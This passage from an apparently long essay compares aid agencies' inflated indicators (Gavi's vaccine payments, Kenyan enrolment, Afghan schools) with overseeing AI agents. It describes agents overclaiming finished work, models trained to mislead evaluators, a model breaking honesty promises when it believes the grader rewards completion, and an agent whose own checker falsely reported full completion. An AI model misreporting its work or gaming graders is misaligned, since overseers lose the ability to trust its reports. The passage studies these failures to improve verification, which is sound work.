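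Every agency tended to do worse as countries became less stable, but by very different amounts. Honig's model compares a country about as stable as Armenia was in 2014 with one about as fragile as Nigeria. Between the first and the second, the predicted rating falls by more than half a point for an agency with the least autonomy in the data and by about 0.06 points for one with the most.

Honig's explanation is that field staff know things headquarters cannot verify, such as that the minister backing a project is about to lose his job. Staff who have to meet preset targets can't act on this knowledge, and they eventually stop gathering it. In South Africa, both USAID and Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) wanted to improve municipal governments. USAID at first sent trainers and counted sessions and attendees. DFID placed advisers in the municipalities for two or three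 years and let them set the goals they would report on. USAID's attendance figures were accurate, but even people who worked on the project saw little sign that the training had helped. DFID's advisers changed some of the municipalities' practices, though Honig does not consider their project an overwhelming success.

Tight targets should therefore do most harm where conditions are unpredictable and the work is hard to measure. *Navigation by Judgment* (Honig, 2014), a working paper that shares its title with a later book, supports the point about measurement. The advantage of autonomy was concentrated in work such as building an organisation's abilities, where accurate outputs are hard to define, and not in work such as road construction. Honig's case studies suggest that autonomy may even do harm in the most predictable and measurable work.

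The evidence about targets is weaker than one would expect from the number of projects. Honig's main measure of autonomy includes whether an agency uses the recipient government's own financial systems and how predictable its funding is, but not how strict its targets are. Aid experts gave similar scores in a small survey, but they were rating how much field offices could decide, which is not quite the same as how strict the targets were. The nine agencies also rated many of their own projects, although the result held when Honig controlled for who did the rating. USAID, the most prominent example of management by targets, is not among the nine because it did not give its projects overall ratings. The direct evidence that targets caused the trouble comes from eight case studies in Liberia and South Africa.

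### The reply from defenders of measurement

Armstrong (2010), who writes a blog on results-based management, warns that without real accountability for results, the people who pay for aid will eventually stop seeing it as legitimate. Armstrong puts some of the blame on donors, who are casual about baselines and use logframes mainly to plan projects rather than to manage them. On this view, the problem is less the logframe itself than how donors use it.

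Gasper reports an older defence of logframes, from a 1986 study that advised the British aid ministry on whether to adopt them. Basil Cracknell and a colleague argued that the table gives busy officials a short overview of a project and that its clear format makes people more likely to do the analysis. They thought project objectives were often so muddled that using a logframe was better than having nothing, but warned that it would help only if people used it thoughtfully.

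Some defenders of targets admit that they work badly. Honig (2020), in *Managing Better*, recalls a World Bank executive director who knew that setting targets did not produce the desired results, but saw no other way to steer the organisation. The lack of an alternative explains why targets survive, but it is a weak argument for them.

In Afghanistan, USAID spent $19 million over three years on a programme called Measuring Impacts of Stabilization Initiatives, which compared villages that had received its stability projects with similar villages that had not. The villages with projects scored lower on stability. In some that were reportedly under Taliban control, support for the Taliban increased after the projects. Staff in those villages could hardly have discovered this by judgment alone, because it required a comparison with villages where they were not working. According to SIGAR, the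 US watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, USAID seemed largely indifferent to the implications.

Honig's results and this one are compatible. Counting the people at a training session and comparing villages with and without a project are both measurement, but only the comparison tests whether the work achieved its purpose. For work that headquarters cannot measure well, Honig recommends treating field staff as trustworthy until they prove otherwise, and selecting and training them accordingly. This remedy is harder to apply to agents, which hide gaps in their work so often that an overseer who trusted them by default would accept many false reports. An overseer can still keep the useful part of Honig's remedy by letting an agent choose its methods, while fixing in advance how someone will test the result.

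### Work that is expensive to verify

Agents may also do worst on the tasks that are hardest to write indicators for. METR found that when progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as recreating an existing program, looking for security flaws or making code run faster. They were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary. METR did not isolate ease of verification as the cause of this difference, but it is a plausible one, since an agent that can easily check its work can find and correct many of its own mistakes before it stops.

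If that is right, agents are more likely to fall short on tasks where it is harder for an overseer to tell whether they have. Measuring something easy to count instead, such as the number of sources in a market analysis, is tempting but would repeat the mistake of measuring canals to learn about poppies. It could also make the work worse, because an agent that can count its own sources can keep adding them until it reaches the target.

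It is better to split the task. In the market analysis, ordinary indicators are enough for checking whether the sources exist and whether the figures match them, because both are easy to verify. Judging whether the recommendation is sound requires an expert. Before the work starts, the overseer can decide which questions the expert will answer, how many conclusions the expert will examine, and what result would count as failure. If the budget doesn't cover even this limited review, the plan should list the soundness of the recommendation as unverified, because readers will otherwise tend to treat the accurate citations as evidence of good advice.

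### A logframe for moving 400 modules

In this invented example, a company sells software that bills subscribers every month. The software has 400 modules (files of code) that calculate dates with an old library, a collection of ready-made code that they share. The library's developers no longer fix its security flaws, so the overseer asks an AI agent to move all 400 modules to a new library. After six days, the agent reports, "400 of 400 modules moved, all tests pass."

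The overseer could have written this logframe before the agent began.

| Level | What should happen | Indicator | Means of verification | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The billing software stays secure | For the next year, every security fix to the date library reaches customers within seven days | The new library's list of fixes, compared with the company's release records | The company keeps someone responsible for installing fixes |
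| Outcome | The software bills customers as before, without the old library | With the old library deleted, the new version gives the same date and amount as the old version for all 50,000 renewals in the past year | A colleague runs both versions on a clean computer and compares the results | The company releases the new version, and the new library's developers keep fixing flaws |
| Output | 400 modules use the new library | All 400 modules on the list saved at the start count as moved, and all 1,200 original tests pass | A script that searches the code, and a test run by the overseer from the saved copy of the tests | The two libraries give the same answers in cases that the tests leave out |
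| Activities | The agent edits and tests each module | Every module has an edit followed by a test run, and the agent lists any case it was unsure about | Version history and transcript | The new library can do everything the modules need |

The word "moved" needs a definition. Here, a module counts as moved if it no longer uses the old library, directly or through other code, and its own original tests pass. Saving the list of 400 modules at the start also matters, because otherwise the agent could drop 15 awkward ones and truthfully report that it had moved all the remaining 385.

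Both halves of the agent's report belong in the output row, and neither establishes that customers will receive the right bills.

Suppose a subscription starts on 31 January and renews a month later. February has no 31st day, so the old library moves the renewal back to 28 February, while the new one carries the extra days forward to 3 March. All 1,200 original tests use mid-month dates, so they pass with either library. The agent's report is true, but the company bills some customers three days late. The assumption in the output row has failed, and checking the report against the transcript would not reveal it.

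Comparing the old and new versions on last year's renewals would cover the ends of months. If last year had no 29 February, the overseer should add some leap-year cases by hand. If the old version contained a billing error, the new version could match it only by repeating the error, so the overseer should also decide beforehand who may approve a difference.

The other rows are still useful. If the comparison fails, the script and the tests can help find the modules responsible. The security indicator will not produce a result for a year, which is far too late for deciding whether to accept the agent's work, but it would show whether the move was worthwhile.

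The overseer can give the agent the logframe along with the task and ask it to report on each row separately, including anything it did not check. After six days, an honest report might be, "I moved all 400 modules and all 1,200 original tests pass, but I have not run the billing comparison."

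## Finding out what a good report earns

After fixing the indicators, the overseer should find out who gains if they look good. One way is to trace a number from the person who first records it to the person who acts on it, asking at each stage what would have happened if it had been 10% lower. Nobody had much reason to inflate a vaccination count if a lower one would only have changed one line of an annual report, but somebody did if it would have cost a nurse a bonus or a ministry a grant.

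The motive to inflate a figure can arise at any stage of reporting. Clinic staff record the doses, district offices add up the registers, and a ministry sends the total to donors. *Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2014), from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, points out that people at each of these levels may want to meet the benchmarks for renewed funding. They may want this even if they gain nothing personally, just as a head teacher may add 50 invented pupils to the roll only to get the school another teacher.

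For some indicators, such as inflation, a lower number is more favourable. In Cameroon, the official price index implied that prices rose by 3.1% a year between 1996 and 2001, while household surveys implied 4.6%. The Center for Global Development could not say whether a miscalculation, a difference in method or politics was responsible. An overseer can use a motive to decide where to look, but it is not evidence that anyone acted on it.

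### Twenty dollars a child

The best-known case in development aid is Gavi's immunisation services support programme. From 2000, the vaccine alliance offered poor countries US$20 for every additional child they reported as having received DTP3, the third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The reports came from governments' administrative data. Gavi says its board chose this source because managing by performance requires timely figures, and because the board wanted to strengthen governments' record-keeping instead of setting up a parallel system.

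Because Gavi paid for additional children, a country could earn money by exaggerating only if the exaggeration grew from year to year. A country that reported 1,000 children too many every year would still have reported the correct increase.

*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared official reports from 193 countries with estimates from household surveys, in which interviewers ask parents about their children's vaccinations. The countries in Gavi's programme had reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, but the surveys implied only 7.4 million. Gavi had paid $290 million, and the researchers calculated that the survey figures would have justified $150 million.

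According to the University of Washington, where the researchers worked, the programme covered 51 countries. Six overstated the increase fourfold, ten more than twofold and 23 less than twofold, while eight understated it. The payments can hardly explain the understatements, because these cost the countries money. The gap was especially wide in Niger and Mali, where coverage was almost 100% in the official figures but closer to 50% in the surveys.

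Stephen Lim said the team did not know exactly why the sources differed so much. Health centres might keep poor records, or supervisors might press their staff to meet targets. But the gaps began to widen at about the time Gavi started funding the countries. A critic writing for the Center for Global Development objected that the study had examined only one explanatory factor, a Gavi agreement, although the countries and the surveys must have differed in many other ways.

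The study's worldwide figures are another reason for caution about attributing the gap to the payments. When Gavi started, official reports put DTP3 coverage at 81% and surveys put it at 69%. By 2006 the figures were 90% and 74%. The gap had grown from 12 points to 16, so most of it existed before Gavi paid anyone. But most of the 193 countries were not in the programme, so the payments could have widened the gap by more than four points in the countries that received them.

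### Gavi's reply

Gavi suspended the payments and asked a group of experts to examine the data. It also defended the programme. The study had found no misuse of funds, and household surveys tend to give lower figures than other sources, perhaps because they rely on mothers to remember how often their children were vaccinated.

Early in 2009, Gavi and the World Health Organization (WHO) calculated a much smaller sum. They found that Gavi might have overpaid eight countries by a total of $30 million to $40 million, and four more countries still needed checking. Most of that total was about $33 million that Gavi had approved for one country, but it had paid only half of this so far. Gavi also objected that Lim and colleagues had included two countries that never received a reward, had counted start-up grants along with the rewards, and had filled gaps in the survey data with modelled values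 without allowing for the uncertainty.

If Gavi was right about the two countries and the start-up grants, the $140 million estimate of the overpayment was too high, whatever the true vaccination rates were. But Gavi's own estimate is probably too low. Gavi compared the countries' reports with coverage estimates by WHO and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which are partly based on those same reports. Any exaggeration in the reports would therefore have partly carried over into the estimates Gavi checked them against.

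Gavi described the overpayment as just over 1% of its total disbursements, which include money unrelated to reported vaccinations. The overpayment is between 10% and 14% of the $290 million, and the share would be higher if the start-up grants were excluded.

The Center for Global Development's *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring* (2008) argued that the truth usually lies between surveys and administrative data. Mothers forget doses, but health workers may tick a box without giving an injection, or vaccinate the same child twice during a campaign. The article recommended better checks on the reports, and perhaps penalties for persistent gaming, but cautioned against treating the Lancet study as a case against paying for results.

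Gavi later tightened its rules, though the original programme had ended by then. According to the Center for Global Development's *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (2014), countries applying for a newer type of grant had to arrange independent checks of their administrative data, conduct two household surveys every five years, and explain any discrepancy of more than 5% between coverage estimates.

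### Who misleads whom

To separate the effect of a payment from ordinary bad record-keeping, researchers need a comparison case with the same bad record-keeping but no payment. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2014) presents two such comparisons from African countries. One suggests that governments misreported vaccinations to a donor, and the other that schools misled their own governments about enrolment.

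For vaccination, the researchers compared DTP3 with measles. The same health systems gave both vaccines and recorded them in the same way, but Gavi paid only for DTP3. After the payments began, the ratio of reported to surveyed coverage rose for DTP3 but stayed constant for measles. Worse record-keeping alone should have raised both ratios. *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, the researchers' summary for the Center for Global Development, puts the resulting overestimate of DTP3 coverage at 5% across 41 African countries.

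For schools, Sandefur and Glassman compared official enrolment figures with 46 surveys from 21 African countries. Official enrolment grew about a third faster than enrolment in the surveys, a difference of 3.1 percentage points. They found no such bias outside Africa. They then studied what happened when governments abolished school fees. Schools that had relied on parents' money now received a government grant for each pupil, so schools that listed more pupils received more money.

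The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in the gap between official and surveyed enrolment in countries that abolished fees and subtracts the change in countries that did not. This removes any trend that affected all the countries equally. The gap was 2.4 points before governments abolished fees and grew by roughly 10 points afterwards.

The clearest example is Kenya, which abolished fees in government primary schools in 2003. The education ministry's enrolment figures jumped, but the Center for Global Development's *Seeing Like a State in Africa* (2013) reports that two independent series of surveys showed no rise. Schools that reported more pupils received more teachers and money, while parents answering a survey had no such reason to exaggerate.

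Some of this gap could have arisen without anyone lying. School rolls list registered children, while surveys often record who has attended recently. Once registration is free, parents may register a child who seldom comes, or register the same child at two schools. A head teacher could then send the ministry an accurate copy of an inflated roll. Ending fees changed the incentives of parents and schools at the same time, so we can't tell from the timing alone which of them caused the jump.

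Growth in private schools is a less likely explanation. *Can Free Provision Reduce Demand for Public Services?* finds that net enrolment in Kenya's free schools stagnated after 2003 while private schools grew quickly. If the ministry's records had missed pupils at private schools, its total would have been too low rather than too high.

The two cases call for audits in different places. If a ministry is exaggerating to a donor, the clinic registers may be accurate, and an auditor could expose the false total by adding them up again. In Kenya, the ministry's total could match the school rolls and still be wrong, so an auditor would have to count the children.

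### The evidence from 71 surveys

A later study, *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage* (Dolan and MacNeil, 2017), seems to contradict the vaccination result. Dolan and MacNeil expected DTP3 figures to be more inflated than others because health agencies often use them to judge performance and Gavi had once based payments on them. They compared official figures with 71 national surveys of the same groups of children, for DTP3 and four other measures: the first dose of the same vaccine, the third dose of polio vaccine, and the tuberculosis and measles vaccines.

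Official coverage was higher than survey coverage for all of the vaccines. The median gap was 27 percentage points for DTP3, and across the vaccines it ranged from 26 for tuberculosis to 30 for measles. Countries eligible for Gavi's support had larger gaps than other countries, but again this was not specific to DTP3.

A gap of this size can arise without anyone cheating. Suppose a health ministry relies on an old census and believes a district has 10,000 infants when it has 12,500. Clinics vaccinate 9,000 of them and report the number correctly. Official coverage is then 90%, but true coverage is 72%. The error would be about the same for every vaccine, which is what Dolan and MacNeil found.

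The survey method widened the gap as well. Dolan and MacNeil counted a vaccination only if a card confirmed it, so a vaccinated child whose parents had lost the card counted as unvaccinated. The true exaggeration is therefore probably smaller than 26 to 30 points. The comparison between vaccines is less affected, because a lost card removes the evidence for all of them.

But the study cannot settle whether Gavi's payments caused exaggeration, because it covers children born or due for vaccination between 2009 and 2013, after Gavi suspended the payments in December 2008. If governments had inflated DTP3 figures to earn $20 a child, they would have had little reason to keep inflating them more than figures for other vaccines once the money stopped. Sandefur and Glassman's comparison with measles covers the years in which Gavi was paying.

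Paying for DTP3 might also have led to exaggeration in the other figures. A clerk who gets used to rounding up one column may round up the rest, and comparing the columns would not reveal it. However, this would not explain why the exaggeration of measles coverage stayed constant while Gavi was paying.

The results are consistent if incentives added a modest exaggeration to a much larger error that had other causes. The Center for Global Development's 2014 report, which Sandefur and Glassman helped write, itself says that Gavi's payments may not have caused even most of the discrepancy. A direct test would be to track the difference between DTP3 and measles in the same countries before, during and after the payments, using the same kind of survey throughout.

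Dolan and MacNeil's result counts against the broader worry that any prominent indicator becomes less accurate than other indicators. After 2008, DTP3 was still the usual measure of how well a vaccination programme was doing, and its figures were no less accurate than the others.

Official figures did not become more reliable when the payments ended. The Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism* examined how much WHO and UNICEF adjusted governments' vaccination figures between 1999 and 2017. The average size of the adjustments stayed at about six percentage points, but their direction changed. In 1999, upward and downward adjustments nearly cancelled out. By 2017, WHO and UNICEF were reducing low-income countries' figures by an average of six points. They cut more than a quarter of these countries' figures by at least ten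 points and raised only 1% by that much.

The trend also appears in vaccines that the countries had used throughout, so early problems with new vaccines don't explain it. The Center says it does not know the cause. WHO and UNICEF may have become stricter, so the governments' figures may not have become worse. Gavi also introduced payment for performance in another grant programme from 2012, so ending the $20 reward did not remove every financial incentive.

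A shift in the direction of the errors is worse for an overseer than the unchanged average suggests. Averaging many reports brings the result closer to the truth when some are too high and others too low, but if nearly all are too high, more reports only make the overseer more confident in a wrong number.

### What an AI agent gains

For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent of Gavi's $20 is a high score in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or a program that runs tests.

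Suppose the task is to review 240 files, and the grader sees only the final report. An agent that reads 50 files and claims to have read all 240 gets the same full marks as one that did read them all, because their reports look the same. A grader that rewards completeness will give lower marks to an agent that reads 50 and admits it. Over many attempts, training on these marks makes false claims more likely, though the developer never asked for them.

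A simple model shows what a better grader would need. Let a report that the grader accepts as complete score 1, a false claim that it detects score 0, and an honest admission score *a*. If the grader detects a share *c* of false claims, a false claim scores 1 − *c* on average. Among agents that have left work undone, training therefore favours lying whenever

1 − *c* > *a*.

If the grader cannot detect false claims, it can remove the incentive to lie only by scoring an admission as highly as a finished job, and then the agent has no reason to finish. A grader that detects some false claims can reward both honesty and finishing. For example, if it detects half of them and gives an admission 0.6, finishing scores 1, admitting a gap scores 0.6 and hiding it scores 0.5 on average. The same reasoning applies to Gavi, which for years paid on the reported number and so gave a country nothing for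 admitting that its records were poor.

### Two ways training can go wrong

In the example of the 240 files, the grader gives high scores to the wrong behaviour. AI researchers call it specification gaming when a model does what the scoring rule rewards but not what its designers wanted. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2016 case in which an AI playing a boat game scored points by circling and repeatedly hitting the same target.

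A model can also learn the wrong goal from a grader that makes no mistakes. In goal misgeneralisation, a model learns a goal that earned the same reward in training as the intended one, and keeps pursuing it in situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour. In the standard example, developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was on the right during training. The agent learned to run to the right instead, and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else.

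A reporting habit could develop in the same way. If an agent finished every task in training, a confident report of success was always honest and always scored well. The agent might learn to end every job with such a report, including the first one it fails to finish.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the grader rewarded false reports, the developer should let the grader see the transcript or check the files. If the grader was accurate but the tasks were too easy, the developer would need to add tasks the agent cannot finish and give the highest available score on those tasks to reports that honestly describe the failure, because a stricter grader would give the same scores on the existing tasks.

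Even that may not be enough, according to Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They are concerned about models that learn to aim at whatever the grader seems to want. Such a model would report its failures honestly on the new tasks, because it would correctly guess that honesty scores well there. It would score the same as an honest model, but it might behave differently wherever it believed that nobody was checking, or that the checker cared only about completion.

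### Evidence that training rewards matter

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model with an imperfect grader can produce work that looks correct but isn't. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method that rewards a model for outputs people are likely to approve.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write programs for difficult coding problems. Human evaluators usually tried only two or three simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest of the roughly 34 tests that came with each problem. They then gave students with programming experience ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The students did not know whether the model had written it before or after training.

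Training raised the students' approval by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how many programs were correct. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students accepted the trained model's programs 18.3 points more often. The trained model had learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed the students' tests, and its code was harder to read.

The result was similar when a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. In one version of the experiment, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before the model's training and 65.1% afterwards. The trained model chose its evidence in more misleading ways and sometimes made it up.

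This is good evidence for specification gaming, because Wen and colleagues measured the same model before and after training and knew which answers were right. But the models were small and from 2023, the evaluators had only three to ten minutes, and the models were not reporting on long jobs they had done themselves. An overseer who spends an afternoon checking would probably catch more errors.

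Højmark and colleagues studied larger models and changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a company leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the documents showed an AI model acting on either preference, so the copies had no example to imitate.

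Højmark and colleagues had to give the grader and the leadership opposite preferences. In earlier trials they had described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. They also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise that it was being tested.

Both copies then received a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. The researchers applied this procedure to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in its reinforcement learning.

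| Version | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference grew almost fivefold during training. Before it saw any of the documents, the late version also broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so it already behaved much as if the grader rewarded completion.

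The researchers ran a broader check using harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly chose the style that the documents said the grader preferred as training went on. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and the company's leadership, or between either of them and European law, its choices changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the late version had merely become better at absorbing any documents.

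All the o3 versions came from training for capability, before any safety training, so the 87% does not describe a model that people can use. Breaking a promise in order to finish a task is also different from misreporting the work afterwards. But there is some evidence from newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Anthropic also weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

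These results make it plausible, but don't establish, that training causes some of the overclaims that Smyth and colleagues counted in file reviews. A real incentive probably accounted for only part of the error in the vaccination figures, and an agent may likewise misreport for other reasons, such as losing track of a long job or getting wrong information from a subagent.

A more direct experiment would train two copies of a model on the same long tasks. One copy's grader would see only the final report, and the other's would compare the report with the transcript. If the first copy then overclaimed more on new tasks, the difference in grading would be the cause. Including some unfinishable tasks in only half of the training runs would help distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Højmark and colleagues did this.

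### Incentives the overseer creates

An overseer usually can't find out or change how a developer graded a model, but the rules for accepting the agent's work are easier to inspect. Some overseers run a script that sends the agent back to work whenever it reports a problem and stops only when it reports success. This can produce a false report even from a fairly honest agent. Suppose a task is impossible, and the agent admits this four times out of five and otherwise falsely reports success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a false report within ten attempts is 89%.

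The overseer can avoid this by letting the script also stop when the agent admits failure, and by reading the earlier reports before accepting a later one. If nine attempts ended because the same file was missing and the tenth report doesn't mention it, the file is the first thing to check.

The overseer can also try a rough version of Højmark and colleagues' experiment by giving the same job to two copies of the agent, telling one that a complete review will pass and the other that an accurate list of gaps will pass. If only the second mentions the unread files, the agent's honesty depends on what it thinks the overseer wants, and its other clean reports deserve more checking. Two equally honest reports are less informative, because the agent may have recognised the test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the preferences openly, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a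 test and sided with the user.

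## Collecting evidence the reporter did not write

Knowing what a worker gains from a good report helps the overseer decide how closely to check it, but not whether it is true. To judge that, the overseer needs evidence, preferably from a source the worker could not influence. A clinic register and a blood survey may both suggest that 80% of children are immune to measles, but a nurse who wanted a higher figure could alter the register more easily than the survey.

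The table below ranks sources of evidence, starting with the ones the reporter controls most.

| Source | Examples | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report | A project's progress report; an agent's final message | What the reporter claims | Whether any of it happened |
| Records the reporter writes | School rolls; an agent's notes, checklists and tests | Whether the report agrees with the reporter's own records | Whether those records are true |
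| Records that another system makes | Bank statements; the tool results in a transcript | Which payments or commands went through, and when | Whether the work was any good |
| The finished work | A visit to a school; the changed files | What exists on the day of the inspection | How it got there, and whether it will last |
| A fresh measurement | A household survey; a test run on the overseer's computer | Whether someone else gets the same result | Anything the measurement was not designed to detect |
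| A check the reporter did not expect | An unannounced visit; hidden tests and planted defects | How good the work is when nobody has prepared for the check | The quality of whatever the check leaves out |

The table ranks evidence by how much control the reporter has over it, not by how accurate it is. A survey team that is completely independent of a health ministry can still make larger mistakes than the ministry does. Not every claim needs evidence from the bottom of the table. The transcript is enough to show that an agent ran a command, but showing that customers will get correct bills requires a fresh measurement.

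### Looking for schools in Afghanistan

USAID counted school enrolment among its main achievements in Afghanistan. *Watchdog casts doubts on key USAID Afghanistan achievement* (Igoe, 2015) reports the agency's claim that enrolment rose from 900,000 pupils in 2002 to more than eight million in 2013. The figures were based on data from the Afghan education ministry, which had to fund schools and pay teachers.

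In May 2015 the education minister, Asadullah Hanif Balkhi, told parliament that nonexistent schools had received funding and that the ministry's system for tracking schools was imprecise. The following month, in a letter to USAID that Igoe quotes, SIGAR repeated allegations that former officials had doctored statistics and embezzled money, and that insecure parts of the country had no active schools. The ministers who made these allegations were blaming their predecessors, so they may have had motives of their own. USAID replied that its monitoring did not rely solely on the ministry's data.

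SIGAR then visited schools in ten provinces between October 2015 and October 2018, and reported the results in *Observations from Site Visits at 171 Afghan Schools Funded by USAID* (2019). Inspectors arrived during school hours, filled in a standard questionnaire, and took photographs with cameras that recorded the time and GPS position. The photographs showed the condition of each school and helped to prove that the visit had taken place. The inspectors found 168 of the 171 schools open and in use.

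This evidence hardly tests the allegations, because SIGAR visited some of the 566 schools that USAID had built or repaired, whereas the minister was talking about schools that existed only in the ministry's records. A school that USAID paid a contractor to build is one of the least likely to be imaginary. To test the allegation, inspectors would have had to pick names from the ministry's list and try to find the schools. The visits also covered only ten of the 34 provinces, and only six of USAID's 29 schools in Kunduz. If security limited where inspectors could go, they would have missed the places the ministers were most worried about.

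The visits also lasted only one to four hours, so they could show that a school was open that morning, but not how many days a week it opened or how many of its registered pupils usually attended. The inspectors asked an official at each school about enrolment and attendance, so that information was still self-reported. Their own observations were more reliable. They found that only 86 of the schools had enough tables and chairs and that 68 had no electricity, and SIGAR sent USAID four urgent letters about buildings that might be dangerous.

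SIGAR accepted that the number of children in school had risen a lot. USAID was therefore probably right that there had been an increase, but neither the ministry's data nor the visits could show whether the total was eight million or much lower.

### What household surveys get wrong

Researchers used household surveys to check the enrolment and vaccination figures discussed earlier because surveys ask families directly instead of relying on schools and clinics. But *Monitoring vaccination coverage* (Cutts, Claquin and colleagues, 2016) explains that surveys also have errors.

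Interviewers miss some children because the list of households may leave out a conflict zone or homeless families, or because nobody may be at home. Vaccination teams tend to miss the same children, so these gaps usually make vaccination coverage look too high.

For the children they do reach, interviewers copy the doses from a vaccination card. If the family has lost the card, interviewers can look for a record at the clinic or ask a parent. By 2016, national schedules in developing countries included more than twice as many vaccines as in 1980, so parents had more to remember. Parents may forget a dose, which makes coverage look too low, or report a missed dose as given out of embarrassment, which makes it look too high.

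These errors can partly cancel out. Suppose clinics have vaccinated 800 of the 1,000 children in a district, but 200 of the 800 have lost their cards. Counting only cards would give a coverage estimate of 60%. If interviewers also accept parents' answers, 30 parents of vaccinated children without cards might forget the vaccination, and 40 parents of unvaccinated children might wrongly say yes. The survey would then count 600 + 170 + 40 = 810 children as vaccinated, or 81%, which is close to the true 80% even though 70 children are misclassified.

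Precise estimates also require many more interviews. According to Cutts and colleagues, if survey planners expect about 85% of one-year-olds to have had their third dose of DTP vaccine, they need 240 interviews to estimate coverage to within ten percentage points, but 1,989 to get within three. Most households have no child of the right age, so interviewers would have to visit nearly 10,000 homes for the more precise estimate. Such a survey takes at least a year from planning to final report, by which time a ministry may have made its next budget.

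A survey also isn't fully independent of the register, and agreement between two sources is reassuring only if they don't go back to the same person. The health worker who gives the injection fills in both the vaccination card and the register. If the worker does so without giving the dose, the two records will agree and both will be wrong.

### Paying for ground truth

Many low- and middle-income countries depend on the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme that the United States supported for more than 40 years. In early 2025 the US government abruptly ended that support. It cancelled a $236.8 million contract with ICF, the company that runs the programme, halting more than two dozen active surveys, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*.

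The programme continues in a reduced form. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reports that the Gates Foundation contributed $39 million and Bloomberg Philanthropies $4 million, and that 15 surveys were under way by May 2026. The DHS Program describes the funding as interim support for some of its services. The Gates grant ends in 2028, and the foundation has had little success in attracting other donors.

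The poorest countries would lose the most if DHS surveys stopped. The surveys supplied 16% of the data on deaths among children under five in the UN's 2024 population estimates, but 57% of the data for the least developed countries. Without the surveys, health ministries would still publish figures, but fewer people could tell whether those figures were right.

Checks are easy to cut because stopping them causes no visible problems. An overseer who funds an agent's work and its verification from the same budget will be tempted to spend the verification money on more work, especially if the reports are favorable. Setting aside computing time and expert hours for verification before the agent starts is safer.

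### What an agent leaves behind

The software that runs an agent usually saves the transcript automatically, so nobody has to rely on the agent to keep one. But some parts of the transcript deserve more trust than others. The agent writes its own messages and any visible reasoning, while tools produce the results. Those results are less independent when the agent wrote the tool itself, which is common.

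*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents wrote scientific papers. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to evaluate four variants of a method at each of two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that everything had finished. This checker took its list of experiments from the launch program instead of the plan, so it reported "41/41" complete although four planned experiments had never run. The agent kept relying on the checker in later reviews.

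An overseer who searched the transcript for evidence of completion would have found a genuine tool result with a perfect score. Rerunning the checker on another computer would have produced the same score. Only a comparison with the original plan would have revealed the gap. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 of the agents' runs by hand and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them.

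Inspecting the finished work can catch errors that the transcript doesn't show. If an agent claims to have put a new version of a website online, the overseer can check which version the server is running. But reading a file doesn't change it, so OverclaimBench had to measure coverage from transcripts.

The overseer should re-run the work on a clean computer, using the copy of the tests saved at the start. This shows whether the result depends on something specific to the agent's computer, such as a leftover file. A successful re-run shows that the result is repeatable, but the result can still be wrong if the program makes the same mistake every time.

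Hidden tests are harder to pass by accident or by gaming, because the agent cannot shape its work around them. Wen and colleagues trained a model to pass two simple tests per problem, and its programs often failed the remaining tests. But hidden tests cover only the situations their writer thought of. Once the overseer shows the agent a failed test and asks for a correction, that test is no longer hidden, so the next round needs new ones.

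When an agent's task is to review files, the overseer can plant defects in them and see how many the agent finds. The defects should go into a copy of the files, so that nobody releases them by accident. Suppose the agent reports six of ten planted defects, along with 30 genuine ones. If the two kinds are equally hard to find, the agent finds about 60% of defects. The files therefore contained about 30 / 0.6 = 50 genuine defects, and the agent missed about 20 of them. This estimate is rough, because finding six out of ten is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, which would put the number of genuine defects between 34 and 115. If the overseer plants obvious mistakes, the estimate of missed defects will be too low.

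### Checking a report claim by claim

With these sources, the overseer can check the report one claim at a time. The first step is to list every statement that evidence could confirm or refute. This includes statements in the notes the agent attaches to its code changes, because later developers may rely on those notes. A sentence that makes two claims should become two entries. Plans, opinions and specific admissions of doubt don't need checking.

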